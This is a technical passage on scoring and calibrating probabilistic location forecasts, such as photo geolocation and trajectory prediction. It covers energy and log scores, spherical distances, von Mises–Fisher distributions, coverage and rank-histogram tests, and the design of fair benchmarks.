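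They argue, however, that the percentage is the wrong thing to look at. The expected energy score includes the term ½E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. When that term is large, any difference between forecasts' scores looks small in percentage terms. Whether we can tell two forecasts apart depends on how large the average difference in their scores is compared with how much the difference varies randomly from case to case. The Diebold–Mariano test measures this by dividing the average difference by its standard error.

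In a simulation with 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero, the energy score gave strong evidence against the forecast (a test statistic of about 4 or more) when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideally suited to this simulation, reached that level at 0.4 and −0.4. The variogram score reached it at 0.6 and −0.5, so it did slightly worse than the energy score even though its percentages were much larger.

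Ziel and Berk also tried a new score that multiplies the average CRPS of the coordinates by a separate score for how the coordinates depend on each other. This new score was more than twice as sensitive as the energy score in percentage terms but gave weaker test results.

By the same calculation, the three-town example needs few photos. The forecast that wrongly treats the coordinates as independent scores 4.9 km worse on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 6.6 km across photos. With about 30 such photos, the expected difference would be four standard errors. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard photos, so they would probably need more, but many contain thousands.

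The energy score did not do as well in every test. Ziel and Berk's second simulation used 256 forecasts and several kinds of error, all equally bad by the log score. The energy score's average test statistics ranged from about 3 to 8, compared with 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score could not detect errors in the mean.

Alexander and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the energy score. The variogram score with *p* = 0.5 outperformed it overall when they fitted models to commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, with eight variables in each dataset. Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations had 5 or 15 variables. So the main evidence in the energy score's favour comes from two dimensions, the number needed for a place on a map. It seems reasonable to expect something similar for an object in a room, which needs three, but this is an extrapolation.

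*Marginalization Consistent Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregular Time Series* (2024) describes the energy score as unreliable, citing a 2023 study by Marcotte and colleagues, and adds that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. By that rule, if 100 samples were enough for one number, a two-coordinate position would need 10,000. This seems too pessimistic for computing the score, which consists of average distances, because the sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size in any number of dimensions. However, detecting a subtle error in a forecast of many variables may well take a very large number of cases.

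The energy score is therefore a sound main score for positions on a map, provided that there are enough cases and someone checks whether differences in score are larger than chance would produce. If the shape of the region matters, as it would for a search, the log score is worth adding.

### Scoring whole trajectories

A forecast of where a car or pedestrian will go contains a position for each of many moments. We can compute the energy score at each moment and average the results, or treat the whole trajectory as one point in a space with many dimensions.

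Shahroudi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts that give the same probabilities for a vehicle's position at each moment but connect the positions into different trajectories. The road has two lanes, one unit apart. The first forecast gives the vehicle a 50% chance of staying in the left lane and a 50% chance of staying in the right. In the second, the vehicle switches lanes, with a 50% chance of each direction. If the vehicle actually stays in its lane, and the forecasts are scored separately at one moment before the possible switch and one after it, both have an average energy score of 0.25. Scored on the whole trajectory, the first gets 0.35 and the second 0.65.

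The energy score was proposed for trajectories in 2024, when the standard measure was minADE, the average error of the closest of several sampled trajectories. The proposal included a comparison of the two measures on five well-known pedestrian datasets, using three prediction models and three ways of drawing samples from each model. One sampling method, NPSN, is a neural network that chooses the samples, while another, quasi-Monte Carlo, spreads them evenly over the model's distribution.

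For the best of the three models, NPSN had the lower minADE on every dataset, averaging 0.21 against 0.29 for quasi-Monte Carlo. Both averaged 0.76 on the energy score, where quasi-Monte Carlo did better on three of the five datasets, by at most 0.03. NPSN's large advantage in minADE therefore came from having one trajectory close to the truth, and it largely disappeared when the score included every trajectory.

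Researchers have since used the energy score for other kinds of movement. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) applies it to both endpoints and complete 60-step trajectories, using the probability the model gives each trajectory. It divides the distance between two trajectories by √60, which gives a typical distance per step in metres. It also reports the error of the most probable trajectory, because a model that predicts only one path can have a lower point error but a worse energy score.

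The argument about two dimensions does not apply here, since 60 positions on a plane have 120 coordinates. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026), which covers simulations of how drivers follow the car in front, still uses the energy score. The log score would need a reliable density for whole trajectories, and the CRPS would need a rule for combining time points. The paper also uses the variogram score to check how the time points depend on one another.

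## What changes when positions lie on a globe?

The example with three towns used a flat map, which is accurate enough over a few hundred kilometres. But geolocation models can place a photo anywhere on Earth, and over longer distances, ordinary arithmetic on latitudes and longitudes can make both the guesses and the scores wrong.

### Where arithmetic on coordinates fails

Longitude runs from 180° west to 180° east, and the two ends are the same line, which crosses Fiji. Guesses at 179° east and 179° west, both at 17° south, are only about 213 km apart. Software usually stores these longitudes as 179 and −179, which average to 0, so the mean guess falls in the South Atlantic, about 16,200 km from Fiji. A CRPS computed from the stored numbers is also misleading, because it counts a 2° error across the line as 358°.

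*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives an example using 24 hourly wind directions recorded at JFK Airport in New York. With north written as 360°, the ordinary mean was 232.5°, roughly south-west. Writing north as 0° instead moved the mean to 82.5°, almost due east. A mean that treats 0° and 360° as the same direction is 6.3°, just east of north, under either label.

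Treating directions as points on a line can also distort estimates of uncertainty. Zito and Kowal (2023), in *The projected dynamic linear model for time series on the sphere*, fitted a standard linear model to wind directions from an Australian weather station. The model overstated the uncertainty because it treated each jump between 360° and 0° as a real change in direction.

A degree of longitude also shrinks towards the poles, from about 111 km at the equator to 56 km at 60° north and 19 km at 80° north. A model that spread its probability evenly over all latitudes and longitudes would therefore put a third of it within 30° of a pole, where only 13% of the Earth's surface lies.

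Averaging coordinates can give the wrong midpoint even far from the 180° line. For the forest track that could be in Québec (say 47° north, 70° west) or southern Scandinavia (58° north, 14° east), the average is more than 900 km from the true halfway point.

The solution is to treat each place as a point in three-dimensional space. On a sphere with a radius of 1, latitude *φ* and longitude *λ* become

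(cos *φ* cos *λ*, cos *φ* sin *λ*, sin *φ*).

We average these three coordinates over all the guesses and then move the result straight outwards to the surface. Two exactly opposite places average to the centre of the Earth, so they have no mean location. Kulkarni advises software should not silently report a mean direction in such cases.

### Great-circle distance and opposite points

The energy score is the average distance from a draw to the truth minus half the average distance between two draws. With great-circle distance, the obvious choice on a globe, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

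On a globe, any place's shortest distances to the North and South Poles add up to about 20,015 km, half the Earth's circumference, because every place lies on a shortest route between the poles. The same is true of any other pair of opposite points.

A forecast that puts half its probability on each pole is, on average, about 10,008 km from the truth, wherever the photo was taken. Two draws from it coincide half the time and are 20,015 km apart the other half, so their average distance is also about 10,008 km, and half of that is about 5,004 km. The score is 10,008 − 5,004, or about 5,004 km.

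A forecast that puts half its probability on a point on the equator in Ecuador and half on the opposite point in Sumatra gets the same score for every photo, as does a forecast spread evenly over the whole globe. If the photo came from one of the poles, the Ecuador and Sumatra forecast scores no worse than it would for any other photo, even though it gave no probability to any place within 10,000 km of the truth.

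*Strong Negative Type in Spheres* (Lyons, 2019) analyses the underlying geometry. A distance has "negative type" if, for any ensemble of red points and any ensemble of blue points, the average red–blue distance is at least the mean of the red–red and blue–blue averages. This is equivalent to the squared energy distance never being negative, which makes the energy score proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the score is strictly proper if the two sides of this inequality are equal only for identical distributions. Great-circle distance has negative type but fails this stricter condition, because the two sides are also equal when the red points are one pair of opposite points on the globe and the blue points are a different pair.

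Lyons's proof also helps to explain what the great-circle score measures. The distance between two points is proportional to the share of all possible hemispheres that contain one point but not the other. Substituting this into the energy score gives

great-circle energy score = 20,015 km × average of (*P*(*H*) − 1{*y* in *H*})²,

where the average is over all hemispheres *H*, *P*(*H*) is the forecast's probability for *H*, and 1{*y* in *H*} is 1 if the photo came from *H* and 0 otherwise. Each term is the Brier score for the question "Was the photo taken in this hemisphere?" If a forecast treats opposite places alike, its answer is 50% for practically every hemisphere. Each Brier score is then 0.25, which gives 5,004 km.

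### Measuring straight through the Earth

Using straight-line (chord) distance removes the problem. If *d* is the great-circle distance and *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, the chord is 2*R* sin(*d*/(2*R*)). The energy score with straight-line distance is strictly proper in three-dimensional space, and every distribution on the Earth's surface is also a distribution in that space, so the score is strictly proper on the surface too.

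The table gives the scores, in kilometres, of three forecasts for a photo that came from one of the poles.

| Forecast | Great-circle distance | Chord distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each pole | 5,004 | 3,186 |
| Half on each of two opposite points on the equator | 5,004 | 5,824 |
| Spread evenly over the globe | 5,004 | 4,247 |

Great-circle distance and chord distance hardly differ for small errors. A great-circle error of 1,000 km is a chord of 999 km. But the largest possible error is 20,015 km along a great circle and only 12,742 km along a chord, so chord distance penalises guesses on the opposite side of the planet somewhat less.

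Other changes can also make the score strictly proper. Lyons points out that raising the great-circle distance to any power between 0 and 1 is enough, although the score is then no longer in kilometres. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, study a broader family of scores that replaces distance with a measure of similarity, called a kernel. Zito and Kowal use the kernel exp(−*θ*), where *θ* is the angle between two points from the centre of the sphere.

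Steinwart and Ziegel give a test for kernels that depend only on this angle. We write the kernel as a weighted sum of wave patterns on the sphere, ordered from coarse to fine. The score is strictly proper exactly when every pattern except the constant one has a positive weight. The kernel based on great-circle distance fails because it gives zero weight to every second pattern, the ones that look the same at opposite points.

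They also prove that for any score of this kind, even a strictly proper one, some pairs of distributions have no places in common yet get almost the same expected score. For example, one forecast could cover the black squares of an extremely fine chessboard and another the white squares. This is hardly a defect for locations, since each white square is right next to a black one.

### Does the flaw matter in practice?

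The globe's shape matters very little for most photos. Lyons proves that a distribution can tie with another only if it gives some probability to both a region and the region opposite it. Most land is opposite ocean, so this shared probability is usually small. If a model put 99% of its probability on one town and spread 1% evenly over the globe, it could move only that 1% to the poles without changing its score.

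Near-ties are a bigger concern. Dufour and colleagues mention that a model might confuse Ireland and New Zealand, which are almost opposite each other on the globe. Suppose a model is shown a photo and correctly gives 50% each to Dublin and Invercargill, which are about 19,150 km apart. Its score with great-circle distance is 4,788 km. An uninformed model that spread its probability evenly over the globe would score 5,004 km, only 4.5% worse. With chord distance, the two scores are 3,178 and 4,247 km, so the uninformed model is 34% worse.

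The flaw is much more serious for compass headings, which are positions on a circle, because models often have to weigh two opposite headings but seldom two opposite places on Earth. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* notes that statisticians have extended the CRPS to such variables, and the natural extension uses the smaller angle between two headings as the distance. A model might see that a street runs north–south but not which way the camera faces, so it gives 50% to north and 50% to south. It scores 45° whatever the true heading, the same as a model that wrongly answers "east or west" or one that has no idea.

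Chord distance avoids all these problems and is no harder to compute, so it is the better choice for the energy score. Great-circle distance is still fine for reporting the errors of single guesses.

### A bell curve for the sphere

The usual equivalent of a round bell curve on a sphere is the von Mises–Fisher distribution. *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (2024) traces the version for an ordinary sphere to a 1953 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher. On a sphere with a radius of 1, its density at a point *x* is

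*f*(*x*) = *κ*/(4π sinh *κ*) · exp(*κ* *μ*·*x*).

Here *μ* is the centre of the distribution, and *μ*·*x* is the cosine of the angle between *μ* and *x*. The concentration *κ* controls how sharply the distribution peaks. As *κ* approaches zero, the distribution becomes uniform over the sphere. When *κ* is large, the distribution is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√*κ* radians in each direction, which is 6,371/√*κ* km on Earth.

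The probability within an angle *α* of the centre also has an exact formula:

(1 − exp(−*κ*(1 − cos *α*))) / (1 − exp(−2*κ*)).

Setting this to 0.9 gives the 90% radius.

| *κ* | Approximate standard deviation | 90% radius | Density at the centre, compared with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,015 km | 4,410 km | 20 times |
| 100 | 637 km | 1,370 km | 200 times |
| 4,059 | 100 km | 215 km | 8,118 times |

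Programmers should avoid computing sinh *κ* directly. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, it exceeds the largest number a computer can store once *κ* passes about 89, so a standard deviation below roughly 675 km would cause an error. An equivalent formula for the logarithm of the density is

log *f*(*x*) = log *κ* − log 2π − log(1 − exp(−2*κ*)) − *κc*²/2,

where *c* is the chord from *x* to *μ*, measured in Earth radii.

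A single von Mises–Fisher distribution is round and has one peak, so a model needs a weighted mixture of them to represent several candidate places. *Sphere2Vec* (2023) credits Izbicki and colleagues with bringing such mixtures to geolocation in 2019. Kordopatis-Zilos, Galopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging EfficientNet and Contrastive Learning for Accurate Global-scale Location Estimation*, describe a version that divides the Earth into cells and gives each cell one component, centred on the training photos taken there. A neural network sets the weights from the photo. Training sets each component's concentration, which then stays the same for every photo. The model can therefore represent uncertainty about which cell is right, but it can't be more precise about a landmark than about an ordinary field in the same cell.

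Dufour and colleagues' version predicts the weights, centres and concentrations from each photo. Zito and Kowal prefer the projected normal distribution, which comes from drawing random points from a three-dimensional bell curve and moving each one to the sphere's surface along the line from the sphere's centre. This distribution can be lopsided or have two peaks, even on opposite sides of the sphere.

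### Log scores in bits per steradian

A density on a sphere is probability per unit of solid angle. The unit is the steradian, and the whole sphere measures 4π, or about 12.57, steradians. On Earth, one steradian covers about 40.6 million square kilometres. A uniform forecast has a density of 1/(4π) everywhere, so its log score is always log₂(4π), or about 3.65 bits. (One bit is 0.69 nats, and each bit corresponds to a factor of two in density.)

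A model that averages more than 3.65 bits does worse than spreading the probability evenly over the globe without looking at the photos. That baseline is easy to beat because land covers only about 29% of the Earth's surface, so spreading the probability evenly over land alone gives 1.87 bits for any photo taken on land. A calibrated von Mises–Fisher forecast with a standard deviation of 100 km averages about −7.9 bits. This score is negative because the density at the true location is typically above 1 per steradian.

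Published figures may use other units. The uniform forecast scores 28.9 bits when density is measured per square kilometre. Dufour and colleagues divide their log scores by three, the number of coordinates in space, so they list the uniform forecast as 1.22. Their printed formula for the von Mises–Fisher log score also mixes units. The first part is in bits, but the term *κ* *μ*·*x* is in nats and must be multiplied by log₂ e, about 1.44, to convert it. Software that followed the formula literally would add 44 bits to the score of a perfect guess with *κ* = 100, which would discourage sharp forecasts.

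Some models predict a point anywhere in three-dimensional space and then move it to the Earth's surface. Their densities are probabilities per unit of volume, so we can't compare them with densities per unit of area. If we spread a forecast on the sphere through a shell around the surface that is one-thousandth of the Earth's radius thick (about 6 km), the density per cubic Earth radius is about 1,000 times the original density per steradian, and the log score appears to improve by 10 bits. Halving the thickness adds another bit. These extra bits come from predicting that photos are taken on the Earth's surface and don't measure how well the model predicts where on the surface they were taken.

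Dufour and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of score for this reason. On street-level photos, one of their models that works in space has a log score of −5.01 per coordinate, and one that works on the sphere has −1.51, but the second makes slightly better single guesses. To compare them fairly, we would have to add up the first model's density *p* along each line from the centre of the Earth:

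*f*(*u*) = ∫ *p*(*ru*) *r*² d*r*,

where *u* is a point on a sphere with a radius of 1 and *r* is the distance from the centre. The factor *r*² is there because a narrow cone around the line widens as it moves outwards. The result is a density per steradian. A simpler alternative is to draw samples from both models, move them to the surface and compute the energy score with chord distance, which doesn't require a density.

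## How can one test whether stated uncertainty is calibrated and useful?

The CRPS and the energy score reduce a forecast to one number, which is enough to rank models but doesn't show what is wrong with them. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes this as a known practical limitation of evaluating forecasts by their scores alone. In the earlier latitude example, where the true standard deviation is 100 km, a forecast with the right centre and standard deviation has an expected CRPS of 56 km. A model could score 70 km instead in several ways, each of which needs a different remedy. It could state a standard deviation of 20 km, which is far too confident, or 228 km, which is far too cautious. It could also state the right standard deviation but centre every forecast 70 km too far north.

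### Counting how often regions contain the truth

The simplest check is to draw a region for each photo and count how often it contains the true place. For a round bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in each direction, the 50% disc has a radius of 1.18*σ* and the 90% disc, as before, 2.15*σ*. Errors in *σ* have a large effect on coverage:

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 50% disc | Coverage of 90% disc |
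|---|---|---|
| Half the true one | 16% | 44% |
| Correct | 50% | 90% |
| Twice the true one | 94% | 99.99% |

*Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (Yin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for systems that work out an aircraft's position by matching aerial images to a map. The benchmark checks coverage, which is how often the predicted region contains the true position, at 50%, 90% and 95%. Coverage of 99.99% is a fault when the target is 90%. The benchmark also reports the regions' area, because a model can always raise its coverage by drawing larger regions.

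Observed coverage also varies by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every result. For a proportion *s* measured on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). With 200 photos and a true coverage of 90%, it is about 2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model's observed coverage will usually fall between 86% and 94%. We would need about 320 photos to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model's 90% regions contain the true location only 85% of the time.

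Discs don't suit a distribution with several peaks. The natural alternative is the highest-density region, which is the smallest region that holds the required probability and may consist of separate areas. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, describe a way to check these regions without drawing any of them:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 places from the model's distribution for a photo.
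2. Compute the model's density at each of these places and at the true one.
3. Record the share of the draws that have a higher density than the true place.

If the share is 0.72, the true place is inside the model's 90% region but outside its 50% region. Over many photos, a calibrated model's shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one calculation per photo is enough to test every level at once, which is stricter than testing only 50% and 90%.

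The method needs a density, and it works poorly for a short list of exact points. In the three-town example, the 90% region must contain all three towns, so its coverage is 100% even if the model is honest. For such lists, it is better to check the stated probabilities directly. If a model gives each of many towns a 40% probability, about 40% of those towns should be correct.

### Where does the truth fall within the forecast?

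The standard check on forecasts of a single number is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the true one. For the earlier bell curve centred on latitude 45° with a standard deviation of 1°, a true latitude of 46° gives a PIT of 0.84. A calibrated model's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

When the histogram isn't flat, its shape gives a clue to the fault, as Gneiting and colleagues explain. A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, because too many true values fall in their tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bars are generally enough. With 200 photos and 20 bars, each bar should contain about 10 photos, but chance alone will often give 5 or 15.

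For an ensemble, we can use the rank of the true value instead. If we sort 19 sampled latitudes together with the true latitude, the true one should be equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. Three groups of weather researchers independently proposed this test, called the "rank histogram", in 1996 and 1997.

To rank places on a map, we first turn each one into a number, using a rule that Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) call a pre-rank function in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*. We apply it to the sampled places and the true one, then rank the numbers as before. One option, based on the energy score, in effect measures how far each place is from the others. If the true place is usually the most isolated of the 20, the ensemble is too narrow. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble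 Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, proposed a related function, band depth, which measures how central a place is within the set.

Allen and colleagues recommend using several simple functions rather than one complicated one, because each simple function tests something specific. The earlier example of a road running north-east shows why this helps. The photo could be from anywhere along the road, but the model reports a round bell curve with the right spread in latitude and in longitude. Over many such photos, the rank histograms for latitude and longitude would both be flat. Ranking the places by their distance from the road, with opposite signs for its two sides, would produce a sharp hump, because the truth is always near the middle. Ranking them by position along the road would produce a U shape.

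### Measuring errors in standard deviations

Robotics and navigation researchers often use a single number, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). For a round bell curve, it is the squared distance between the centre and the true place, divided by *σ*². For an elongated one, it is

*q* = **d**ᵀ*R*⁻¹**d**,

where **d** is the error as a vector and *R* is the covariance matrix, which describes the stated spread in every direction. An error of 10 km therefore counts for more in a direction in which the model claimed to be precise.

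If the stated spread is right, each dimension contributes 1 to *q* on average. The average of *q* over many cases, called the ANEES, should therefore be 2 for places on a map and 3 for objects in a room. A higher value means the model is overconfident, and a lower one means it is too cautious. Some researchers divide the ANEES by the number of dimensions so that the ideal is always 1, as in *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026).

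We also need to know how far from the ideal a calibrated model might land by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum of the *q* values has a chi-squared distribution, and *Iterated Invariant Extended Kalman Filter (IterIEKF)* (2024) describes how to derive a 95% range from it. For ten runs in three dimensions, the range for the average *q* is 1.68 to 4.7, according to *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024). For 200 photos on a map, it is 1.73 to 2.29.

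The ANEES is sensitive to outliers. Suppose *q* is 1 for 99 photos and 101 for one photo. The average is exactly 2, even though the model was too cautious about most photos and extremely overconfident about one. In one of Naveen and colleagues' tests of a language model, the average was 72 and the standard deviation was 690, so a few very large values must have dominated the average. All the *q* values are therefore worth examining. On a map, the share of *q* values below 1.39 is the coverage of the 50% region, and the share below 4.61 is the coverage of the 90% region.

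The ANEES can also be right when the shape of the stated distribution is wrong, because it uses only the distribution's centre and covariance. For the three towns, a calibrated list of probabilities and a bell curve with the same centre and covariance would both have an ANEES of 2, although the bell curve peaks in open country.

Combining different kinds of cases can also hide faults. For the five weather variables that Yi and Seo forecast, the ideal value is 5. Before correction, their model averaged 4.2 for forecasts one hour ahead, which is slightly too cautious, and 6.3 for forecasts twelve hours ahead, which is overconfident. An average over the two would have been close to 5.

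### A population map that passes the tests

A forecaster can have the right coverage while ignoring the photos and always giving the same map of where photos come from. If a test's photos are spread around the world in proportion to population, that map is a population map. Lemos and colleagues prove that a fixed forecast like this has perfect coverage for highest-density regions at every level. Yet the population map gives India, where about 18% of people live, a probability of about 18% even for a photo of the Eiffel Tower.

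Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, explain this by asking what information a forecast is calibrated for. A forecast that ignores all the evidence can be ideal relative to no information. It can even satisfy auto-calibration, a fairly strong condition that requires outcomes to follow a given distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. A forecaster that always issues the population map meets this condition because the outcomes follow that map.

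Conditional calibration also requires the probabilities to match the frequencies within groups of photos that share some feature. The population map fails this test because far more than 18% of photos with signs in Hindi will come from India. The same check can expose errors that cancel out when all the forecasts are pooled. Gneiting and colleagues discuss Hamill's hypothetical forecaster, who hands each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. Together they give an almost flat PIT histogram, and their 90% intervals contained the truth 89.5% of the time. Separate histograms for the three students would reveal the faults.

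The groups have to depend only on information the forecaster had. *GT-Loc* (2025) groups photos by the population density where they were taken and reports that errors tend to be larger in sparsely populated areas. This is a reasonable way to report errors, but it would make coverage results misleading. In the three-town example, a calibrated model's region that contains A and B holds 75% of the probability. The region contains the true location of every photo from A or B and of none from C, so the model would look overconfident about C even though it is calibrated. Grouping photos by the population density around the model's own best guess avoids this problem.

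Groups also become small quickly. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) instead describes fitting a regression that uses a case's features to estimate how often the region contains the truth in similar cases.

Lemos and colleagues offer another test, which needs only samples from the model. For each photo, we choose a reference point, draw a circle centered on it that passes through the true place, and record the share of the model's samples that fall inside. A calibrated model's shares again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The population map passes if we choose the reference points without looking at the photos. It fails if we use the best guesses of another model that is good at the task, because the true place will usually be much closer to that model's guess than a random draw from the population map, so the shares will pile up near zero. Lemos and colleagues prove that, under mild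 conditions, only the correct distribution passes for every way of choosing the points, but in practice we can try only a few.

### Flat confidence and skill

A model's stated confidence can behave like the population map. Suppose we ask a model for the probability that its best guess is within 25 km of the truth. Its guess is that close for 90% of the easy photos, which make up half the set, and for 50% of the hard ones. One version of the model gives a probability of 70% for every photo, while another gives 95% for easy photos and 45% for hard ones.

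The expected calibration error, a common summary, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The first version gets a perfect zero because 70% is its overall accuracy. The second gets 5 percentage points, although its answers are much more informative.

Gneiting and Resin show how to split an average score so that this becomes visible:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

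Miscalibration is the improvement we would get by replacing each stated probability with the frequency actually observed for it. Discrimination measures how much those frequencies differ between forecasts. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency. With the Brier score, the two versions compare like this:

| | Always 70% | 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 5 points |
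| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| Brier score | 0.2100 | 0.1725 |
| Skill score | 0% | 18% |

The skill score here is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty, which equals the proportional improvement over always giving the overall frequency. Flat confidence has no skill, and its good calibration depends on the mix of photos. On a test with only hard photos, the first version's calibration error would rise to 20 points, while the second's would stay at 5.

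Skill scores for positions depend heavily on the baseline. A model with an average energy score of 400 km has a skill of 91% relative to a forecast spread evenly over the globe, which scores 4,247 km with chord distance. If a simple system that only recognised the country scored 300 km, the model's skill relative to that system would be −33%. The evenly spread forecast is still a useful minimum standard, and Naveen and colleagues use one spread over a mapped building to check whether a robot's beliefs are worse than no information.

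A map of where photos usually come from is a more demanding baseline, but how demanding depends on the photos used to make it. In the street-level dataset that Wei and colleagues used, 24.9% of the training photos but 11.4% of the test photos are from the United States. Matching the test set's mix of countries would require replacing 46% of the training photos with photos from other countries. A baseline map made from the training photos would therefore be easier to beat than one made from a separate sample collected in the same way as the test photos.

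Other tasks have their own natural baselines. For something that moves or changes, the baseline can be "persistence", which assumes that the latest observation will continue to hold. Yi and Seo compared their weather model with persistence, long-run averages and a standard statistical method. Their model's energy score was 11.2% lower than that of the statistical method, the strongest of the three baselines. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on numerical estimates. It divided each model's CRPS by that of an easily interpreted baseline, an estimate based on just five random samples from the relevant data.

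### Does acting on the uncertainty help?

Calibration matters most when a person or another system will rely on the stated uncertainty. Suppose a navigation system has an estimate of its position along a line with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and a model gives a second estimate with a true standard deviation of 200 metres. If the model's stated standard deviation is also 200 metres, the system gives the new estimate a weight of 20%, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 89 metres. If the stated value is 10 metres, the system gives the new estimate a weight of 99%, and the typical error is 198 metres, compared with 100 metres if the system had ignored the model.

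Yin and colleagues' benchmark divides the expected squared error after such an update by the expected squared error without one, so a value below 1 means that the update reduced the expected error. In their early experiments, one way of estimating uncertainty improved the log score over a constant baseline but made the updates worse, partly because it gave too little weight to some estimates that were already accurate. A later version reduced the update error by 7.70% on one test set and 5.46% on another, compared with the constant baseline. These updates were calculated rather than tested in flight, so the benefit for real navigation is still unknown.

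### Designing a fair test

#### A few hard photos

The hardest photos can dominate the average energy score, as they can the average CRPS. Suppose a model scores 20 km on each of 190 photos and 4,000 km on each of the other ten. Its average is 219 km, and the ten hard photos account for 91% of that. Halving the scores on the 190 easy photos would improve the average by 9.5 km, slightly less than the 10 km gained by cutting the scores on the ten hard ones by 5%.

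Capping the score can reward false certainty. If the three towns were 3,000 km apart, an honest forecast would have an average energy score of 983 km, and a forecast that claimed to be certain of A would average 1,800 km. With every score capped at 1,000 km, the falsely certain forecast would do better, averaging 600 km against 916 km for the honest one. Yin and colleagues cap errors at 1,000 metres, but only when they measure single estimates.

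A safer option is to take the square root of every distance in the energy score, which keeps the score strictly proper. If the 200 answers were single guesses, the hard photos' share of the total would fall from 91% to 43%. Reporting separate scores for groups chosen in advance also helps. Yin and colleagues average within each location and then weight all locations equally, so that a location with many images doesn't dominate.

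#### Comparing models on the same photos

Hard photos are usually hard for every model, so it is much more informative to compare two models photo by photo than to compare their averages. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between their scores. If each average has a standard error of 30 km and the correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 13 km. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 42 km. A real difference of 30 km would be fairly clear in the first analysis and invisible in the second.

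These formulas assume that the photos are independent, but photos from the same street or trip are not. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. If our 200 photos came from 20 cities, ten from each, and the correlation within a city were 0.3, the standard error for 90% coverage would rise from about 2 points to 4. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. The usual remedy is to treat each group, such as a city, as the unit of analysis.

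Comparing many models also increases the risk of finding false differences. Ten models make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this by adjusting the results for all pairs together.

#### Errors in the recorded coordinates

The recorded coordinates used as the truth may be slightly wrong. Suppose a model's estimates and the recorded coordinates each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction. If the model correctly states 10 metres, its 90% regions will contain the recorded place only 68% of the time, and its ANEES will be 4 instead of 2. We can correct for this by adding the variance of the recording error, if we know it, to the model's stated variance before checking it. Recording errors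 this small make no practical difference for a model whose typical error is 100 km.

Yin and colleagues also point out that the prediction and the record must refer to the same physical point. A photo of a distant mountain may be tagged with the camera's coordinates, so a question about "the location of this photo" should specify whether "location" refers to the camera or the mountain.

#### Answers seen in training

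A model may have seen a test photo together with its location during training. It can then answer confidently and correctly from memory, which makes it look more accurate and better calibrated than it will be on new photos. To reduce the same problem with numerical questions, Renda and colleagues filtered large datasets by randomly chosen conditions, producing questions such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The answers can be calculated but are unlikely to have been published, although Renda and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage is still possible. For geolocation, the closest equivalent is a set of new, unpublished photos with the location data removed from their files.

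#### Refusals

As with single guesses, ignoring refusals rewards a model for answering only when the photo is easy, and penalising them heavily rewards bluffing. For predictive distributions, a natural middle course is to replace each refusal with the baseline forecast, such as the map of where photos usually come from, so that a model that always refuses has a skill score of zero. Yin and colleagues' update test works this way, because a rejected estimate leaves the navigation system's position unchanged and so scores exactly 1. They also report how often each system gives an answer.

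## What has weather forecasting learned from scoring predicted positions?

Weather forecasters have scored whole distributions for decades because a single forecast can't show how uncertain the weather is. Observations of the atmosphere are incomplete, and two nearly identical starting states can lead to different weather a week later. An ensemble forecast runs the model many times, varying the starting state and often some of the physics. ECMWF's main ensemble has 50 such runs, called members. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a paper on the centre's AI ensemble, says that ensembles have become an integral part of forecasting over the last three decades.

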